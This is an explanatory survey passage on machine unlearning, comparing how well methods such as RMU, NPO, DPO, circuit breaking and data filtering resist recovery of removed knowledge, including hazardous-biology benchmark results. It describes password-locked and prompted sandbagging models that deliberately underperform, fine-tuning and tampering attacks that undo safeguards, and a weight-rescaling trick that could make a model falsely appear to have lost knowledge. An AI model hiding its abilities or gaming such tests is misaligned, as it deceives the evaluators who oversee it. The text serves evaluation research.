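Retrained models are much easier to produce for small image classifiers, which only have to forget a category of pictures. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained networks to sort photographs into ten classes, then used seven methods to make them forget one class. For comparison, they trained ten networks from scratch without that class. They measured CKA between each unlearned network and the retrained ones on pictures from the forgotten class, and counted how many training passes over five of those pictures each network needed to recognise the class again.

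| Network | Accuracy on forgotten class | Accuracy on other classes | CKA with retrained networks | Passes needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.35% | 0.580 | – |
| Retrained | 0.00% | 98.74% | 0.800 | 44–48 (7 of 10 networks) |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 98.98% | 0.517 | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
| SSD | 0.00% | 97.39% | 0.603 | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.90% | 0.630 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
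| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 97.87% | 0.087 | did not relearn (0 of 3 runs) |

All four unlearning methods in the table look almost perfect by accuracy, but the unlearned networks' hidden states differ from those of the retrained networks by more than the retrained networks' differ from one another. The retrained networks, which never saw the class, have a CKA of only about 0.80 with each other, so a score below 1 would mean little by itself.

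Most of the retrained networks also learned the class from five pictures, so recovery alone does not prove that a network had kept any knowledge of it. SSD and POUR-D recovered sooner than the retrained networks and stayed more accurate on the other classes, which is better evidence of leftover knowledge. SCRUB recovered fastest, but by then it classified none of the other pictures correctly, so it may have recovered quickly because it had begun to put every picture in one class.

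Amnesiac had by far the lowest CKA of the four and did not recover within the time allowed. A large distance from the retrained networks can therefore mean either that a method left the class in place or that it scrambled the class, and CKA alone cannot distinguish the two.

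## Recovery experiments on suppressed knowledge and capabilities

Probes and similarity scores can show what a model still encodes after unlearning, but not whether anyone could use it. Recovery experiments test this by trying to bring back suppressed knowledge or abilities with prompts, steering or limited training. Recovery often takes little effort, and ten training examples are sometimes enough. It is harder to show that the model had the knowledge all along rather than learning it during the test.

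### Telling recovery from fresh learning

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) counts unlearning as a failure if someone can restore significant accuracy without updating the weights, or by updating them only with data that reveals little or nothing about the target knowledge. In either case, most of the restored answers must have come from the model.

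Experiments that retrain a model on the forgotten material itself need a baseline, because a model can also learn new material very quickly. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and outputs it. The correct output Y is either 1 or −1, and training minimises ½(θ − Y)². At θ = 0 the model contains no information about Y. The gradient there is −Y, so a single step of size 1 moves θ to Y, the correct output. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, construct a richer representation that also contains no information about the answers but lets the model learn them in one step.

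Even with a baseline, the difference in learning speed may be small. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that a model learned facts about twice as fast when it already had a weak trace of them (21.1% against 9.7% per epoch early in training). *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines the difference between bringing out an ability and teaching it.

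*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) makes it easier to tell recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge by splitting the forgotten facts into two sets, T and V. Deeb and Roger retrain the unlearned model on T and test it on V. The facts are independent, like the years of unrelated events, so learning T doesn't help the model guess V. If accuracy on V rises, the retraining has undone something that was hiding both sets. As a check, they trained a model on some invented birthdays and tested it on others it had never seen. It scored at most 31.2% on multiple-choice questions, not far above guessing.

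Their main measure is a ratio:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

Lucky guesses keep the recovery rate well above zero. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned one 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 80% of the accuracy above chance.

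Comparisons between unlearning methods also need to control for accuracy before relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* points out that the rise in accuracy during relearning is hard to interpret when methods start from different accuracies, so it compares models that have forgotten equally well.

### Models trained to hide a capability

Researchers can be sure what a model knew if they hide an ability themselves. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this with supervised fine-tuning in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a model to give good answers to a task when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model's poor answers when it did not. Without the password, the resulting model performs like the weak one.

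By one definition, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A request to translate like a professional is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies the ability. A password-locked model has its hidden capability by this definition, since the password contains no information about how to do the task.

Fine-tuning without the password recovered the hidden performance with little data. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of it. One demonstration cannot teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning clearly recovered an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one carries less information and is easier to memorise. Demonstrations from one recognisable group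 of problems also unlocked performance on other groups, and fine-tuning could unlock capabilities locked with different passwords.

Recovery was less complete when the demonstrations were often wrong or the model could not imitate them well, and adding more did not help. Reinforcement learning could still recover most of the performance if the researchers could recognise good answers and the initial demonstrations were not too poor.

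Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built a more robust version with circuit breaking, a method developers normally use to suppress harmful output. It trains LoRA updates at several layers to keep the hidden states for harmless text unchanged and to turn those for harmful text at right angles to their original directions. Later layers therefore receive scrambled input whenever the text is harmful. Hofstätter and colleagues adapted the method so that a password would reveal the hidden ability.

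Prompting recovered the multiple-choice ability of both the password-locked and the circuit-broken models, but steering did not. Only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's programming ability. The two tasks may differ because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while a program needs hundreds of correct tokens in a row. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it, since a test that relied on prompts or steering would have underestimated the circuit-broken model.

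An instruction can hide a model's ability without any training. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) prompted four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to answer MMLU questions wrongly. They found groups of attention heads whose outputs varied together strongly when the model answered honestly. The instruction to answer wrongly weakened this relationship in all four models, whichever of four methods the researchers used to find the groups.

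They then left the instruction in place and switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. This recovered more accuracy than switching off random heads, though the gain varied between models. It lowered accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 percentage points. But finding the heads required running the same model under an honest prompt. An evaluator who can already get honest answers has little need for the method, unless switching off heads found on one task also recovers accuracy on tasks where honest prompting fails.

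### Four regimes of forgetting

An unlearned model has no password that reveals what it still knows, so Xu and colleagues tested this with relearning. They sort forgetting into four regimes by whether it is reversible (relearning restores the forget set) and whether it is catastrophic (unlearning also ruined everything else).

In the main experiments on the six-billion-parameter model Yi-6B, the forget set contained abstracts of scientific papers and computer code. A single unlearning request lowered accuracy on this set by at most 21 percentage points, and relearning restored most of the lost accuracy, so the forgetting was reversible and non-catastrophic. A series of 100 requests did far more damage. The table gives the results for gradient ascent at three learning rates, with relearning on the whole forget set. Accuracy was originally 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

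| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned | PCA distance, unlearned | PCA distance, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

The last two columns come from principal component analysis (PCA). At each layer, the researchers measured how far the average hidden state for forget-set text had moved in the plane of the original model's two main directions of variation, then averaged these distances over the layers. They also measured how far the main direction had turned.

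Before relearning, accuracy had collapsed in all three models, but the PCA distance was more than ten times as large in the one that never recovered. CKA showed a similar split, staying close to 1 where relearning later succeeded and remaining low where it failed. High CKA with collapsed accuracy therefore suggests that unlearning has damaged the output but left most of the internal geometry in place, so a little training can restore accuracy. Xu and colleagues limit this claim to a fixed relearning budget and a fixed source of data. The claim also applies only to widespread damage, since CKA can miss the loss of a few specific facts.

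Forget-set accuracy often ended up above its original level. The researchers suggest that unlearning may strengthen features tied to the forgotten data, but ordinary learning is a simpler explanation, since one model that had forgotten almost nothing (78.8% accuracy after unlearning) also rose to 81.8%. The retain set gives better evidence of recovery, because its accuracy rose from 14.4% back to 65.2% at the lowest learning rate even though the model trained only on the forget set.

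Only one case appeared to achieve the ideal of irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, and it used a method that updates only the most influential parameters. After 50 unlearning requests, relearning on unrelated text raised forget-set accuracy only from 27.8% to 31.5%. In a milder run, relearning on half of the retain set raised it from 37.8% to 46.9%. But neither test used the forget set for relearning, and in the main experiments a tenth of that set was enough to restore performance. Retain-set accuracy had also fallen by 14.1 and 9.6 points in the two runs, which is a lot for forgetting that is meant to be targeted.

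The researchers found broadly similar patterns in Qwen2.5-7B, where the material to forget was mathematics problems. None of the data was hazardous, so the experiments show how these methods behave in general, not how well they suppress dangerous knowledge.

### Neurons that suppress an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the source of this reversibility in single neurons. They estimated each neuron's influence on the probability of a forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of that probability:

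A = h · ∂P/∂h

The value is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it opposes it. Unlearning can lower P by weakening the supporting neurons or by strengthening the opposing ones. In instruction-tuned models with three billion parameters, unlearning facts about celebrities mostly strengthened the opposing neurons. The supporting neurons lost less influence, so later training that disturbs the opposing ones could make the models give the answers again.

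To test this, the researchers retrained the unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set and tested them on other forgotten facts. Retraining raised Llama 3.2's accuracy on these facts from 0% to 68.4% when the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent, 52.6% with RMU, 31.6% with DPO and 18.3% with NPO. The researchers also proposed a training penalty that stops the opposition from growing. With this penalty, retraining raised accuracy to only 14.8%.

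The 0% starting point exaggerates the recovery. The test includes only facts that the model answered wrongly after unlearning, so even random answers would raise the score. The researchers stopped unlearning when accuracy reached 33%, which they treat as about the level of random choice. For the common unlearning methods, retraining Llama on harmless instructions raised accuracy to between 14.3% and 33.3%, which is no better than guessing. The same retraining raised Qwen2.5's accuracy to 63.6% after unlearning with gradient ascent, well above the level of guessing.

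### Safety training and unlearning on hazardous biology

Łucki and colleagues made the most direct comparison of safety training with unlearning, using the biology questions in WMDP. They took an existing RMU version of the chat model Zephyr 7B and trained two more versions, one with NPO and one with DPO. They trained the DPO version to prefer a refusal over the correct answer to questions on hazardous topics. For scoring, they took whichever of the four option letters the model gave the highest probability, so they could measure its knowledge even if it would have refused to answer.

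| Recovery attempt | Unprotected | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading the answer from an earlier layer | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Removing a direction at each layer | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting selected weights | – | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Optimised text before the question | – | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | – | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
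| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | – | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The last row best separates recovery from learning because the retain set excludes the hazardous material. Ten retain-set examples restored about 92% of the accuracy lost to RMU, 80% for DPO and 66% for NPO. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

RMU left the least information for the test that reads answers from earlier layers, yet it was the easiest to reverse. An evaluator who relied on that test would have ranked the methods in nearly reverse order. Removing directions worked here, although steering failed in *The Elicitation Game*. Łucki and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each layer by comparing the protected model with the original, which gave them more information than most evaluators would have.

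The comparison does not show that DPO or NPO hides knowledge more deeply than RMU. General accuracy on MMLU fell from 58.1% to 57.1% with RMU, 52.1% with NPO and 49.7% with DPO, so some of the accuracy that was not recovered may reflect wider damage to the model. This version of DPO was also unusual for safety training because the rejected responses were the correct answers. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse requests, which would not be expected to lower its accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

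Deeb and Roger tested three methods (RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers) on Llama 3 8B with their stricter split and found equally poor removal. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, including those in a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, the recovery rate was at least 88% after retraining on 628 facts. RMU did not prevent recovery of historical dates even when it was made strong enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25%.

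Results differed for invented birthdays, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that had never seen them would have a rate of about 32%, so these two methods may have nearly removed the facts. Facts learned in a short fine-tune may be easier to erase. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which use such facts, could therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

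A low recovery rate would not prove that the facts had been removed. If a model hid each fact in a different place, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by training a model to hide some birthdays and keep recalling others. Retraining still raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which originally answered 70% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. They then compared attacks through the prompt with tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or hidden states.

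| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Quality of long answers (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM (erasure of language memory) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| TAR (tamper attack resistance) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step restored more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Circuit breaking withstood almost every prompt but not a short fine-tune, much as in the programming test in *The Elicitation Game*. Tampering also overcame the safeguards of every tested model that had been trained to refuse harmful requests.

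The training data included hazardous biology papers, so new learning may have contributed to the recovery, though a single training step is unlikely to teach a model the answers to hundreds of exam questions. RMU resisted the attack better here than the other methods that kept the model fluent, but it was the weakest method in the experiments by Łucki and colleagues. How the methods rank therefore depends on the model and the attack.

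TAR was the only method to resist fine-tuning, and it left a model that struggled to write fluently. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the same problem in unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Versions that had changed on everything recovered little because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Recovery was easy when the changes were mainly on the target material, and the RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy.

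Newer methods can slow relearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) scored how well models had unlearned WMDP biology. After three epochs of relearning, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.49 with NPO but stayed at 0.74 with a modified NPO. With 60 relearning examples, the scores were 0.37 for NPO and 0.64 for the modified version. These relearning budgets are small, so the results show that the knowledge was harder to recover, not that it was removed.

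### Models that never learned the material

The ideal comparison for all these experiments is a model trained without the hazardous text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered data and others after filtering out documents that contained terms linked to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents and had no visible effect on unrelated abilities. The researchers also had to clean up the WMDP biology test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%.

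Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which can teach a model almost nothing about bioweapons, gave the filtered models no hazardous knowledge. But circuit breaking quickly stopped working in the unfiltered model the researchers had applied it to. This was the most telling result, because it is what one would expect if the circuit-broken model still had the knowledge and the filtered models did not.

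The filtered models were also resistant to fine-tuning on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. However, they could answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, because filtering removes facts but not the ability to use information in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

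Filtering may become more effective with scale. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation. For document filtering, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. They also found filtering ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

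In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether active suppression could add to this. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and applied gradient ascent to some of them at regular intervals throughout pretraining. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model then had to be fine-tuned on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
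|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppression during pretraining raised the amount of retraining needed to recover the knowledge about twentyfold, while applying RMU after pretraining raised it by less than half. But even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The difference from the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* is probably partly due to the choice of test. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning the facts that exam questions require.

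Rosati and colleagues dispute that the *Deep Ignorance* results show resistance at all. Their argument relies on the fact that different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, an attention head compares tokens through the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves each dot product, and so the model's output, unchanged. But under plain gradient descent, the same training then moves the queries a quarter as far and the keys four times as far, relative to their size.

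They rescaled the published models in this way and trained them on WMDP biology for 293 updates:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering, but the figures support a narrower conclusion. Matching the unfiltered model on questions used in training reflects new learning. On held-out questions, the rescaled model was still six points behind, though that gap is uncertain with only three runs per model. Rescaling also doesn't explain why the filtered models gained nothing from Wikipedia text. The last row raises a more serious problem for recovery experiments in general, because a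 developer could make a model appear to have lost its hazardous knowledge just by rescaling its weights if the test measured only how quickly the knowledge came back.

### The cheapest recovery for each intervention

The table lists the substantial recovery that took the least effort without training on the forgotten answers. "No test found" marks a gap in the evidence. The percentages for DPO, RMU and circuit breaking are accuracy on WMDP biology questions. The "SFT" rows list refusal and hidden ability separately because they have been tested differently.

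| Intervention | Cheapest recovery shown | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt, removable | Delete the prompt | Original model returns | By construction |
| Safety prompt, left in place | No test found on hazardous knowledge; for a prompt to underperform, switch off some attention heads | Part of the lost MMLU accuracy | Niyigaba and colleagues |
| SFT on refusals | No test found on hazardous knowledge | – | – |
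| SFT to hide an ability | Often one demonstration | Most of the hidden performance on long answers | Greenblatt and colleagues |
| DPO | 10 retain-set examples | 27.9% to 57.0%; originally 64.4% | Łucki and colleagues |
| Steering at run time | Stop the steering code | Original model returns | By construction |
| Embedded steering against harmful output | No test found on hazardous knowledge | – | – |
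| Unlearning with RMU | 10 retain-set examples | 29.9% to 61.6%; originally 64.4% | Łucki and colleagues |
| Unlearning with circuit breaking | At most 16 fine-tuning steps, possibly on hazardous papers | 26% to 66%; originally 70% | Che and colleagues |
| Data filtering | None from unrelated text; a passage in the prompt supplies the answer | Correct answers only with the passage | O'Brien and colleagues |
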